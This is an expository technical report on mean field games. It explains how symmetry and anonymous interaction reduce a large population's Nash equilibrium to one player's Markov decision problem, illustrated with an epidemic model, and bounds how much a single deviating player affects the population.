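# Reducing a symmetric Nash equilibrium in a large population to one player's decision problem

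## Background: games with many interchangeable players, Nash equilibrium and Markov decision processes

A mean field game is a mathematical model of strategic choice in a very large population of similar players, each of whom has only a slight effect on the rest. Economists, engineers and mathematicians use these games to study crowds, road traffic, financial markets and the spread of disease. Their main advantage is that they simplify computation, because the modeller studies one typical player who responds to the distribution of everybody else instead of tracking how every player responds to every other. This simplification needs justification, and it fails in some games.

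Suppose an epidemic is spreading through a city of a million people. Each week every resident decides whether to take precautions, which are a burden but lower the chance of infection. For a resident who takes none, that chance rises with the share of the city that is infected, so each resident's best choice depends on what the others do. A government also sets policy, which affects every resident directly.

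A standard prediction for such a situation is a Nash equilibrium, a collection of plans, one per person, such that nobody gains by changing plan while the others keep theirs. This amounts to a million optimisation problems, which are linked because each person's plan is part of the conditions the others face. Yet researchers who study large populations solve one problem for the residents and one for the government, and say they have found an equilibrium.

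### The finite game

The notation here follows Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*, whose setting has all the parts of the epidemic story. There are N minor players, the interchangeable ones, and one major player, whose state or actions affect every minor player directly however large N is. Time runs over periods t = 0, 1, …, T − 1. In period t minor player i has a state xⁱₜ and picks an action uⁱₜ, each from a finite list. The major player has a state x⁰ₜ and picks an action u⁰ₜ. The empirical distribution μᴺₜ records the shares of the N minor players in each state:

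μᴺₜ(x) = (number of minor players in state x at time t) / N

With only two states, healthy and infected, μᴺₜ comes down to one number, the infected share.

A policy gives the probability of each of a player's actions, given what the player observes. A minor player observes their own state, the major player's state and the distribution, so player i's policy has the form πⁱₜ(u | x, x⁰, μ). The major player's policy has the form π⁰ₜ(u⁰ | x⁰, μ).

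At the start, the minor players' states are independent draws from one distribution μ₀. In each period everyone chooses an action at the same moment. Minor player i then collects the reward r(xⁱₜ, uⁱₜ, x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μᴺₜ) and moves to a new state with the probabilities P(· | xⁱₜ, uⁱₜ, x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μᴺₜ). The major player has a reward r⁰ and transition probabilities P⁰ that depend on x⁰, u⁰ and μ. Given the present states and actions, the players' moves are independent of one another. Player i's total expected reward is

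Jⁱ(π¹, …, πᴺ; π⁰) = E[ Σₜ r(xⁱₜ, uⁱₜ, x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μᴺₜ) ], with the sum over t = 0, …, T − 1.

Neither r nor P carries an index i, and the other minor players enter them only through μᴺ.

Cui and colleagues give an epidemic version with explicit numbers. Its time step is abstract, not a week, and a game lasts 300 steps. The major player's state is the season, of high or low infectivity, which switches at random with probability 0.04 per period whatever anyone does. The government's action is to force precautions or not. "Force" is a little misleading, since a resident can still decline. A healthy resident who takes precautions never catches the disease. One who takes none catches it in a given period with probability

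0.08 × μ(infected) × (0.5 + 1 if the season is high + 1 if the government does not force).

An infected resident recovers with probability 0.02 per period. Infection costs 0.75 per period, and precautions cost 0.25, or 0.75 when the government forces them. The government wants few infections, but forcing precautions has a reputation cost that shrinks as infections rise.

If the major player had a state but no actions, only the season would remain. The season would then be pure common noise, which is randomness that affects all players at once.

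### Nash equilibrium and ε-Nash equilibrium

Let ε be a number no smaller than zero. A profile of policies (π¹, …, πᴺ; π⁰) is an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every minor player i and every alternative policy π̂,

Jⁱ(π¹, …, π̂, …, πᴺ; π⁰) ≤ Jⁱ(π¹, …, πᴺ; π⁰) + ε,

where π̂ stands in the i-th place, and if the major player cannot gain more than ε by a change of policy either. A Nash equilibrium is the case ε = 0. The other players' policies stay fixed in this comparison, but their actions need not. Their policies take μ as an input, so a deviation that shifts the distribution can change what everybody else does.

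In a symmetric Nash equilibrium, all the minor players use the same policy π, and none of them can gain by deviating from it alone. Symmetry is required only of the equilibrium, so a deviating player may choose any policy.

Finding such an equilibrium directly is hard. In *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016) name two obstacles for games of this kind. The first is that players see only their own state and the empirical distribution, and no general theory establishes that equilibria exist under that pattern of information. The second is the size of the game. A hundred residents, each healthy or infected, can be in 2¹⁰⁰ joint configurations, roughly 10³⁰. Tracking only the number infected reduces this to 101, but each of the hundred residents is still optimising against the other ninety-nine.

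### One person's problem: Markov decision processes

A single decision-maker with nobody to outguess has a much easier task. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a one-person problem of choosing actions over time when the current state and action fix the odds of the next state. Its ingredients are states x, actions u, transition probabilities p(x′ | x, u), rewards r(x, u) and a horizon T. Let Vₜ(x) be the most that the person can expect to collect from time t onward, starting in state x. Then V_T = 0, and for earlier times the Bellman equation holds:

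Vₜ(x) = maxᵤ { r(x, u) + Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, u) Vₜ₊₁(x′) }.

The best action today maximises today's reward plus the expected value of tomorrow's state, assuming optimal play from tomorrow on. One computes the value function V backwards from the final period, and the maximising actions form an optimal policy.

The epidemic supplies a two-state example once its surroundings stand still. Suppose the season stays high, the government never forces precautions and the infected share stays at 20%. An unprotected healthy resident then faces an infection risk of 0.08 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 4% per period. Write S for healthy (susceptible) and I for infected. Precautions do nothing for someone already infected, so

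Vₜ(I) = −0.75 + 0.02 Vₜ₊₁(S) + 0.98 Vₜ₊₁(I)

Vₜ(S) = max { −0.25 + Vₜ₊₁(S), 0.96 Vₜ₊₁(S) + 0.04 Vₜ₊₁(I) }.

Precautions reduce the current reward by 0.25 and remove a 4% chance of falling from S to I. They are worthwhile when 0.04 × [Vₜ₊₁(S) − Vₜ₊₁(I)] exceeds 0.25, which means the gap in value between health and infection must be above 6.25. With one period left, the gap is only 0.75. Going backwards, each gap equals 0.75 plus 0.94 times the gap one period later, and the gap first exceeds 6.25 with twelve periods left. It keeps growing from there back to the start. The optimal policy is therefore to take precautions whenever healthy, except in the last twelve periods, when too little time remains for an infection to reduce the total reward by much.

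This policy is optimal if the infected share stays at 20%, but the share would fall if every resident followed it. Nobody would catch the disease, and the infected would slowly recover. After 100 periods the infected share would be about 2.7% and the risk to an unprotected person about 0.5% per period, so precautions would no longer be worth taking at any horizon. An equilibrium policy must be optimal against the infection path that results when everybody uses it, a requirement known as the consistency condition. In the equilibrium that Cui and colleagues computed, residents take precautions only while infections are above a threshold, which fits this calculation.

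### Symmetric rules, anonymous interaction, exchangeable states

Authors use "symmetric" to mean several things, and the argument for solving one problem instead of N relies on them separately. For example, *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), uses "symmetric" and "anonymous" as synonyms and calls a population "homogeneous" when its members share a reward function. This report uses these terms slightly differently.

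Rules are symmetric when all minor players have the same r, the same P and the same starting distribution. The epidemic would lose this property if infection harmed old residents more than young ones. As Cui and colleagues point out, a modeller can often restore symmetry by including a player's type in the state, so that "old and healthy" and "young and healthy" become different states under a single set of rules.

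Interaction is anonymous when the other minor players matter only through their distribution. It would not be anonymous if the residents stood in a circle and caught the disease only from the neighbour on either side. Everyone would face the same rule, but with 20% of residents infected, a person between two infected neighbours would be at greater risk than a person between two healthy ones. Adding types to the state does not easily fix this, because the risk depends on who is next to whom.

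Players' states are exchangeable when their joint probability distribution does not change if the players swap labels. Symmetric rules and anonymous interaction do not guarantee this. If one resident always takes precautions and everyone else never does, the states are not exchangeable, because the cautious resident is healthy more often. If all the minor players use the same policy, their states are exchangeable in every period.

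Exchangeable players can have outcomes that are not independent. In the 20% example, suppose the season is equally likely to be high or low, and a healthy, unprotected resident's infection risk is 4% in a high season and 2.4% in a low one. Each such resident's overall risk is then 3.2%. If infections were independent, two of these residents would both be infected with probability 0.102%. The actual probability is 0.109%, because a high season raises both risks together. This difference is trivial for two people, but in a population of a million, individual luck averages out while the effect of the season remains, so the infected share is predictable only if the season is known.

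### Origins

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered finitely many players. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, considered a continuum of players, in which one player has no effect on the aggregate, and proved that under a restriction on the payoffs an equilibrium exists in pure (non-randomised) strategies. Schmeidler's players act once, whereas Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986), in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, studied play over time and proved that an equilibrium exists when the population's distribution evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the theorem to aggregate uncertainty, where the distribution itself is random.

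Control engineers reached a similar idea through physics. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, called their method the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Each individual's control law must be optimal against the "mass effect" of the population, and the control laws together must produce that same mass effect, which is the consistency condition again. Their companion paper, *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, compares the method with the physics of interacting particles, where one also solves the system by focusing on a single generic member. Independently, Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, drew the same analogy with statistical mechanics and gave the field its name.

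A mean field game differs technically from Schmeidler's kind of game in that, as Laurière and colleagues explain, it never represents the continuum of players. It describes only one player and a distribution, which avoids the delicate measure theory needed to treat a continuum of independent random variables rigorously.

Most of this work assumed that no single player had significant influence. Huang dropped that assumption in *Mean Field Stochastic Differential Games Involving A Major Player*, which adds one influential player to a population whose members are negligible individually but not collectively. Cui and colleagues extended the idea to discrete time and a general model that need not be linear.

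### The reduction, and what it takes for granted

For games with a major player, Cui and colleagues make the reduction in two steps. First, the definition of a Nash equilibrium lets only one minor player deviate from π to some π̂, and by symmetry it does not matter which, so one optimality condition for one MDP replaces N of them. Second, the mean field is the limit of the empirical distribution as N grows, and in that limit one player's deviation does not change it. In their limiting equations, the evolution of the mean field therefore depends on π but not on π̂.

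The argument takes only a few sentences, and it packs in several claims that need proof:

1. If one minor player cannot gain by leaving π, none of the others can.
2. A single deviation has a vanishing effect on the distribution over the whole horizon. The deviator's own share is only 1/N, but the other residents and the government react to the distribution, and their reactions might amplify a small shift.
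3. This remains true when the distribution is random. The season and the government's choices touch everyone, so the mean field may stay random however large N is.
4. The deviator's problem in the limit really is an MDP, with a state that carries enough information to predict what comes next.
5. A policy that is exactly optimal in the limit is nearly optimal with finitely many players. Cui and colleagues prove this with ε of order 1/√N, provided that the transition probabilities, rewards and policies are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs.

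Even with all five, it remains open whether an equilibrium policy exists in the limit and whether the limit captures every equilibrium of the finite game. Cui and colleagues call the first question difficult when policies depend on a random mean field. They also say the limit may miss some equilibria, since the finite game can have equilibria in which the minor players use different policies.

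## How symmetry leaves one optimality condition instead of N

The step from N optimality conditions to one is exact for any finite number of players, whether two or a million, and follows from a simple argument about relabeling the players. Cui and colleagues take this step while describing the limit of infinitely many players, but it does not depend on that limit.

### The relabelling argument

Suppose all N minor players use the policy π, and player i considers switching to π̂. The gain from switching is

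Gᵢ(π̂) = Jⁱ(π, …, π̂, …, π; π⁰) − Jⁱ(π, …, π; π⁰),

where π̂ stands in the i-th place. Leaving the major player aside for a moment, π is a symmetric Nash equilibrium if Gᵢ(π̂) ≤ 0 for every alternative π̂ and every player i. These look like N separate requirements, but they coincide, because Gᵢ(π̂) is the same number for every i.

To see why, take one complete history of the game in which player 3 deviates, meaning every state and action of every player in every period. Exchange the names of players 3 and 8 and leave everything else alone. The result is a history of the game in which player 8 deviates, and it is exactly as probable there as the original history was in the first game:

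- The starting states are independent draws from one distribution μ₀, so exchanging two of them does not change their joint probability.
- A count of how many players are in each state does not change when two players trade names. Everyone therefore reads the same μᴺ as before, and so does the major player.
- The transition probabilities P carry no index, so the player now called 8 moves with the same odds as the player formerly called 3.

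The reward r carries no index either, so player 8 collects in the new history what player 3 collected in the old one. Summing over all histories, player 8's expected reward from deviating equals player 3's. The same exchange, with nobody deviating, shows that the two also earn the same under π. Subtracting gives G₃(π̂) = G₈(π̂), and the numbers 3 and 8 played no special part. What remains is one condition for all the minor players,

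J¹(π̂, π, …, π; π⁰) ≤ J¹(π, π, …, π; π⁰) for every π̂,

and one for the major player.

The argument depends on each of its premises. If player 3 is older than player 8 and infection harms the old more, the two have different rewards. If player 3 is certain to start infected and player 8 healthy, their starting states have different distributions, although this doesn't matter if π is required to be optimal from every state and not just on average over the starting states. If player 5 follows a policy other than π, we can still exchange players 3 and 8, since this leaves player 5 alone, but not players 3 and 5. An equilibrium in which the minor players use two different policies therefore has two optimality conditions, one for each policy.

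*On Matrix Method of Symmetric Games* (2022) gives the general definition of symmetry for a one-shot game, which is that relabelling the players in any way must relabel their payoffs in the same way. Any reordering can be made by repeatedly swapping neighbours on the list of players, so a game with 100 players needs only 99 checks, one for each pair of neighbours, instead of 100! checks.

The argument needs less symmetry than this. In *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation* (2014), a game is symmetric if, for any two players, some relabelling of the whole group takes one to the other and preserves the structure of the game. The circle of residents who infect only their neighbours is symmetric in this sense, because a rotation takes any resident to any other. So one optimality condition is enough for them too, provided their common policy refers to "the person on my left"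 and not to "resident 12". But simplifying the deviator's own problem requires anonymous interaction, which the circle lacks.

### The tagged player's problem

Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, formulate the deviator's problem exactly for a finite number of players. Their game has no major player. In the notation used here, one player, whom they call the tagged player, tests a policy π̂ while the other M = N − 1 players all use π.

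The state of the tagged player's problem is a pair (x, z), where x is the player's own state and z is the distribution of the M others. Unlike μᴺ, z leaves the tagged player out, but anyone who knows x and one of the two distributions can work out the other. In each period the pair changes as follows:

1. The tagged player's choice fixes the probabilities of the player's own next state.
2. In each state y there are M·z(y) other players. Each of them also looks at everybody except themselves, and so sees z with the tagged player added and one player in state y removed. As a formula, this is z + (eₓ − e_y)/M, where eₓ is the distribution with everyone in state x.
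3. Each of them moves independently, with probabilities that depend on y, on π and on the distribution they see. The numbers of players who go from y to the various states therefore follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the count of heads in a series of coin tosses to more than two outcomes.
4. Adding up the arrivals from every y gives the new distribution Z′.

Suppose that in the epidemic 20 of the 100 other residents are infected, it is high season, and no precautions are forced or taken. Each resident's risk depends on the infected share among the other 100. If the tagged resident is healthy, each of the 80 healthy others sees 20% infected and faces a 4% risk. New infections then come from 80 independent 4% chances and average 3.2, while recoveries average 20 × 2% = 0.4.

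A deviator gains nothing from knowing more than (x, z), such as exactly who is infected. This can be shown by working backwards from the last period, where the reward depends only on x, z and the action. Given x, any two lists of infected players with the same z therefore have the same value and the same optimal action. One period earlier, the odds of the next x and z also depend only on the current x, z and action, because the others' policies take nothing else into account, so the list again makes no difference. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date and also rules out any benefit from remembering the past. A policy that is optimal among those based on (x, z) is therefore optimal among all policies, including those that use names and histories.

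Gomes, Mohr and Souza (2012), in *Continuous time finite state mean field games*, assume that players know how many others are in each state but not who they are. By the argument above, a symmetric equilibrium under this restriction remains an equilibrium when players can also see who is in each state. Other equilibria could then exist too. For example, if everybody else treated resident 17 as a special case, a player would benefit from knowing which state resident 17 was in.

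The count of states shows how much this saves. With two possible states and 100 other players, z takes 101 values and x takes two, which makes 202 states. A full record of who is in which state would need 2¹⁰¹. In general, with d possible states, the number is

d × (M + d − 1)! / (M! (d − 1)!).

For a fixed number d of possible states per player, the number of states in the reduced problem grows only polynomially in M, the number of other players. But with ten possible states and 100 other players, it is about 43 trillion, so even an exact symmetric reduction can leave a problem too large to solve by listing its states.

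The problem's size is one difficulty. Another is that the tagged player still partly controls z, because the others respond to a distribution that includes that player. If the tagged resident in the example is infected, the 80 healthy others see 21% infected instead of 20%. Their risk rises from 4% to 4.2%, and the expected number of new infections among them rises from 3.2 to 3.36.

The others' policy can make this influence much bigger. Suppose everyone takes precautions once the infected share they see reaches 21%. None of the 80 takes precautions if the tagged resident is healthy, but all of them do if the tagged resident is infected, which cuts expected new infections among them from 3.2 to zero. In principle, a resident could gain by falling ill to make the others take precautions. An exact finite-player optimality condition must account for such motives, which fade only in a large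 population and under conditions that exclude jumps of this kind.

### Existence and uniqueness

The single condition is still a fixed-point problem, because π appears in it twice, once as the policy being tested and once as the behaviour of everybody else. Höfer and colleagues look for a symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, a common policy that is optimal for the tagged player from every date and every pair (x, z). Their players minimise costs and choose the probabilities a(y) of moving to each state y directly. With a time step of length h and a running cost ℓ, the tagged player's lowest expected cost v satisfies

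v(t, x, z) = minₐ { ℓ(x, z, a/h) · h + Σ_y a(y) · E[v(t + h, y, Z′)] },

and π is an equilibrium if the minimising a is always the one that π itself prescribes, when π is also the policy that generates Z′. The running cost depends on a/h, the rate of movement, so moving with a given probability costs more when the time step is short.

Höfer and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists for any number of players under these assumptions:

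- The permitted probability vectors from each state form a closed, convex, non-empty set.
- The costs are continuous, and the running cost does not depend on the probability of staying put.
- The terminal cost is bounded, and from every state some permitted choice keeps the cost per period bounded as h shrinks.
- The minimisation has exactly one solution.

The last assumption means that there is exactly one best response to each policy of the others. Because the costs are continuous, that response varies continuously with the others' policy. The set of all policies is convex and compact, so by Brouwer's theorem the map from the others' policy to the best response has a fixed point. This fixed point is a policy that is its own best response, which makes it a symmetric equilibrium.

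The epidemic example violates the assumption of a single solution, since a resident can be indifferent between taking precautions and not. But a theorem of Nash, as stated in *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (2010), guarantees that a game with a given group of symmetries has an equilibrium that respects all of them. Applying the theorem to the last period, treated as a one-shot game among the residents and the government, gives an equilibrium in which residents in the same state behave alike. The resulting values become the payoffs of the period before, and one repeats the step back to the first period. Saldi and colleagues had named the players' limited information as an obstacle to proving existence. It is not an obstacle for symmetric equilibria with finitely many states and actions, because the missing information has no value.

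Uniqueness is harder to get. In Höfer and colleagues' counterexample, two players start in the same place, and each chooses once a probability p of moving to a second place. This choice has a cost of p²/(2h), and each player has a further cost of 1 if they end up apart. If the other player moves with probability q, the best response is p = h(2q − 1), cut off at 0 and 1. For h = 2, this has three solutions with p = q, namely 0, 2/3 and 1. At p = 0, both players stay. At p = 1, both move because each expects the other to move, and each has a cost of 1/4 even though they would also have ended up together by staying.

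With h = 1/2, only staying survives. A player who is certain the other will jump responds by jumping half the time, and the best response to that is to stay.

The general theorem follows the same logic. Höfer and colleagues add an assumption of strong convexity, which means that the running cost curves upward in the movement rates by at least a fixed amount γ. A shorter time step then makes the best response less sensitive to what the others do. Below some threshold, any change in the others' policy produces a smaller change in the response, so there can be only one fixed point. Their threshold is

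h < γ / (2 m M b (1 + T)),

where m is the largest number of states a player can reach in one move, T is the length of the game and b(1 + T) bounds the tagged player's costs. Doubling the number of other players halves the time step for which the theorem guarantees uniqueness. When the costs are also Lipschitz in the distribution, a threshold exists that does not depend on the number of players, but it covers only short games.

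This difficulty disappears in continuous time. Two players almost never move at the same instant, so neither player's jump can depend on the other jumping at that moment. Gomes and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique for any finite number of players and any horizon, given uniformly convex movement costs and some regularity. Höfer, Laurière and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Schemes for Markov Perfect Equilibria*, used this uniqueness to compute the equilibrium. Their method starts with any policy for the others, finds the tagged player's best response, assigns that response to the others and repeats. They proved that it converges to the equilibrium at a geometric rate, even in games whose infinite-population limit has several equilibria.

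Computing a symmetric equilibrium is still not easy in general. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that, in one-shot games, finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is exactly as hard as finding Brouwer fixed points. They found the problem tractable when the game has a vast number of known symmetries.

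### Equilibria that the symmetric condition misses

If a symmetric game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium must be symmetric, because relabelling the players in an asymmetric equilibrium would produce a second one. If the game has several equilibria, some may be asymmetric, and the single optimality condition will not find those.

The smallest example has two players who each choose one of two places, A or B. Each receives 1 if they choose different places and 0 if they choose the same one. It is an equilibrium for player 1 to choose A and player 2 to choose B, and so is the reverse. Both players receive 1 in either case. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players choose A with the same probability q. Each then expects 1 − q from choosing A and q from choosing B. These are equal only when q = 1/2, so this is the only symmetric equilibrium. The players choose different places half the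 time, so each expects 1/2. The one-condition method finds only this equilibrium, although both players would receive 1 in either of the others.

Whether that counts against the method depends on what the players can use to tell themselves apart. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, argue that players who interpret every observation in the same way, like clones, cannot settle on an asymmetric equilibrium. A fair coin that sends one player to A and the other to B would give each a payoff of 1 and treat them alike on average, but it works only if each player knows which of the two they are.

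A shared signal that names neither player, such as a weather report, does not help in this game. Given the report, each player independently chooses A with the same probability q, so the chance that they end up apart is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2.

Real players often have something that distinguishes them. Two neighbours at house numbers 7 and 8 could agree that whoever has an odd number goes to A and whoever has an even number goes to B. If the house number is part of a player's state, both neighbours are using the same policy, so the asymmetric equilibrium has become symmetric.

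In this game the loss from symmetry also shrinks as players are added. Suppose N is even and each player's payoff is the fraction of the remaining players who chose the other place. An even split is an equilibrium that gives each player N/(2(N − 1)), while independent coin tosses give an expected payoff of 1/2. The difference is 1/2 for two players and about 0.005 for a hundred. When many players each choose a place by coin toss, the crowd usually splits almost evenly.

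### Players who are not all alike

Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, describes games with K populations. The members of one population share the same starting distribution, dynamics and costs, which may depend on the distributions of all K populations. The relabelling argument holds only when the exchanged players belong to the same population, so there are K optimality conditions, one for each population. The major player can be treated as a population with a single member.

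The tagged player's problem also grows. With 100 interchangeable residents, each healthy or infected, it has 2 × 100 = 200 states. If 50 are young and 50 old, a young tagged resident has to track the number infected among the 49 other young residents and among the 50 old ones, which makes 2 × 50 × 51 = 5,100 states.

Including the type in the state, as Cui and colleagues suggest, turns K conditions back into one, but the amount of work is the same. An old resident never becomes young, so the single MDP splits into K parts with no transitions between them, and an optimal policy must be optimal in every part that can occur. Any game can be made symmetric this way by giving each player their own type. The distribution over types and states then records every player's state, and the single condition contains N different ones, so types help only when there are far fewer of them than players.

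Most real populations are not exactly symmetric even within a type. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2024) shows how to build a symmetric approximation of any finite game of this kind. The method averages each player's transition probabilities and rewards over all reorderings of the other players, so that only the distribution of the other players matters. It then averages over the players and extends the result from the finite grid of possible distributions to all distributions. The largest gap in transition probabilities between the original game and this approximation is α, and the largest gap in rewards is β. Both are zero for an exactly symmetric game.

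If π is an equilibrium of the averaged game with infinitely many players, Yardim and He proved that everyone using π is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, with ε of order

C/√N + C·α + T·β, where C = T²(1 − Lᵀ)/(1 − L),

and L is the Lipschitz constant of the step from one period's distribution to the next. Adding players shrinks only the first term. Differences in dynamics can do more damage than differences in rewards, because they alter the path of the whole population. If L is above 1, their effect can grow exponentially with the length of the game, while the effect of β grows only in proportion to it.

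In the epidemic, suppose infection costs half the residents 0.70 per period and the other half 0.80, and the modeller uses 0.75 for everyone. A resident's total cost under any policy over 300 periods is then off by at most 0.05 × 300 = 15, so the difference between two policies is off by at most 30. A resident who follows the equilibrium of the averaged game could therefore gain up to 30 by deviating, however many residents there are. By comparison, being infected for the whole game costs about 225.

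Dividing the population into groups and averaging only within each group can reduce this error. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, bound the remaining error by two terms, one from the finite number of players in each group and one from the differences between them. Larger groups generally reduce the first term and smaller groups can reduce the second, so the modeller has to balance the two. When the population is large enough for the first term to be negligible, choosing the groups is closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into K groups of similar members.

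Their bound applies to average exploitability, which is the most each player could gain by deviating, averaged over all players. This is a weaker guarantee than an ε-Nash equilibrium, which limits every player's gain. If one player in a thousand could gain 10 and nobody else could gain anything, average exploitability would be 0.01.

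## How much one deviating player changes a large population

The exact finite-player problem includes the tagged player's influence on everyone else, but the mean field method ignores it. Whether this is justified depends on how large the influence becomes after many periods, once the other players have reacted to it and to one another.

### Insignificance defined

Take the game in which all N minor players use π, and a second game in which player 1 uses π̂ instead. Both games run on the same luck, in a sense made exact below. Write μₜ for the distribution at time t in the first game and μ̂ₜ for the distribution in the second. The gap ‖μ̂ₜ − μₜ‖ between them is the sum over all states x of |μ̂ₜ(x) − μₜ(x)|. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no state in common. Player 1 is insignificant if

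max over π̂ of E‖μ̂ₜ − μₜ‖ → 0 as N → ∞, for every t up to T.

The definition does not limit how much a deviation can affect the deviator. Suppose the infected share stays at 20% in a high season without forced precautions. A healthy resident who never takes precautions has a 98% chance of catching the disease within 100 periods, while one who always takes them has no chance. The choice largely determines whether the resident gets infected, but the resident's state changes the city's infected share by at most 1/N.

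The direct effect of one player's deviation is the change it makes to the population distribution when everyone else stays where they would have been anyway. In a population of N players, if player 1 is in state y instead of x, the share in x falls by 1/N and the share in y rises by 1/N, a total change of 2/N. When players belong to separate groups, the direct effect on a group depends on that group's size. Cont and Hu get a direct effect of at most 2/N_k on the average law of a group with N_k members, so in a group of 20 one player can have a direct effect of up to 0.1, even if the whole population numbers a million.

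The deviation also has an indirect effect, because the other players' infection risk depends on μ, and their policies may too. Some of them end up in different states, which changes μ again, and so on. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibria of Finite-State Ergodic Markovian Mean Field Games* (Cohen and Zell, 2024) separates two cases. If the others cannot observe the deviation, it affects them only through the distribution, and the effect is of order 1/N. If they observe everyone's current state and adjust, there may be a "snowball effect".

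### Two copies of the game

To bound the snowball, run the game twice with the same starting states and the same random draws, and let the copies differ only in player 1's policy. Leave the major player out for now. The others' policy and the transition probabilities combine into one rule for a player's next state,

Q(x′ | x, μ) = Σᵤ π(u | x, μ) P(x′ | x, u, μ).

Assume that this rule is Lipschitz in the distribution with constant K, so that for every state x and any two distributions μ and ν,

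‖Q(· | x, μ) − Q(· | x, ν)‖ ≤ K ‖μ − ν‖.

In the epidemic, "the same draws" means that each healthy resident gets one random number between 0 and 1 per period, used in both copies, and falls ill in a copy if the number is below their risk there. If the risk is 4% in one copy and 4.2% in the other, the outcomes differ only when the number lands between 0.040 and 0.042, which happens with probability 0.2%. With more than two states, one can still arrange the draws so that a player who is in the same state in both copies moves to different states with probability ½‖Q(· | x, μ̂) − Q(· | x, μ)‖, the smallest value possible. Sharing draws does not change the probabilities within either copy, so each remains a correct run of the game.

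Now count the players whose states differ between the copies. Call this number Dₜ, and always include player 1 in it, so that D₀ = 1. Each such player adds at most 2/N to the gap, which is therefore at most 2Dₜ/N. A player who is in the same state in both copies parts ways in the next period with probability at most ½ × K × 2Dₜ/N = KDₜ/N. There are fewer than N of these players, so on average at most KDₜ of them join the count. Suppose, pessimistically, that nobody ever leaves it. Then the expected count grows by a factor of at most 1 + K per period, which gives E[Dₜ] ≤ (1 + K)ᵗ and

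E‖μ̂ₜ − μₜ‖ ≤ 2(1 + K)ᵗ / N.

For t = 10 the bound comes to:

| K | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 2.05 (no information) | 0.020 |

With K = 0, nobody responds to the distribution and only the direct effect of 2/N remains. With K = 0.5, the deviation can change the states of about 58 players on average, including the deviator, whether N is a thousand or a hundred thousand, though they make up a smaller share of the larger population. An insignificant player can therefore do real harm to particular people. But the change in the distribution that the deviator faces vanishes as N grows, and the deviator's own optimisation depends on the other players only through that distribution.

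### What each premise does

The finite horizon keeps (1 + K)ᵗ fixed as N grows, but it can be very large. In the epidemic, if nobody takes precautions, the season is high and the government mandates nothing, the infection risk is 0.2 × μ(infected), so K = 0.2. Over 300 periods, 1.2³⁰⁰ is about 6 × 10²³, which makes the bound too large to be useful for any human population.

The true effect is much smaller than the bound, because infected people recover and because someone who would have caught the disease next week anyway adds little to the count by catching it today. Starting from 20% infected, one additional case becomes about 1.5 additional cases on average after eight periods, compared with the bound of 4.3. The effect then shrinks, since the infected share approaches 90% with or without the extra case.

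Accounting for this forgetting gives a tighter bound on the count. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) bounds how one period changes the gap between two distributions, and includes a term for how strongly a player's next state depends on the present one. The same idea works here. Let δ be the largest probability that a player who is in different states in the two copies, but faces the same distribution in both, is still in different states one period later. The factor 1 + K then becomes δ + K for everyone but the deviator. If δ + K is below 1, the expected count never exceeds 1 + K/(1 − δ − K), however long the game lasts. With δ = 0.8 and K = 0.1, this bound is 2, and the gap stays below 4/N.

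Without such forgetting, a deviation's effect can grow exponentially. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states and two actions in which half the players are expected to start on the left and half on the right. The transition probabilities make a small imbalance grow roughly fivefold every two periods until the whole population is on one side. The first imbalance in their game comes from chance, but the same transitions also magnify a deviator's contribution while the imbalance is small.

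The usual tool in continuous time is Gronwall's inequality, which turns a limit on the growth rate into an exponential bound, much like (1 + K)ᵗ. Cohen and Zell point out that it doesn't work for a game that never ends. They study players who care about long-run average cost, and they assume that all transition rates stay above some positive minimum, so the effect of a player's starting state fades exponentially fast. For policies that respond to the actual distribution, they also need a monotonicity condition on costs, roughly that crowding raises the cost of being in a state.

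The Lipschitz premise ensures that a small shift in μ causes a proportionately small response. One part of K measures how strongly the transition probabilities depend on μ. The other measures how strongly the policy depends on μ, weighted by how much an action changes the next state, so steep policies make it large. Suppose the probability that a resident takes precautions rises evenly from 0 at 20% infected to 1 at 21%. Then K is about 4, and the expected count can grow fivefold per period. A policy that jumps has no finite K and needs separate treatment.

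K measures only the size of the others' response, not its direction, so a large K does not prove that deviations grow. For example, when more infections lead to more precautions, the response counteracts the original change. In a numerical example by Cohen and Zell, policies that respond to the actual distribution kept the population closer to its equilibrium than policies based only on the predicted path, and the players' realised costs were lower.

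The derivation also uses the fact that each player has weight 1/N. A firm with 5% of a market has a weight of 0.05 even if it has a million competitors. With finitely many states, a player can change the share of the population in any state by at most their weight, because they are either in that state or not. But if the state is a real number and players respond to its average, one trader could move the average a long way with a huge order. This problem arises in *Linear-quadratic mean field games with Volterra dynamics* (Fontana, Martini and Pham, 2026), which studies a continuous-time game where each player's past has a lasting influence on their state. The costs are quadratic, so deviations beyond some size that does not depend on N cannot benefit the player, and the proof only needs to bound the effect of smaller ones.
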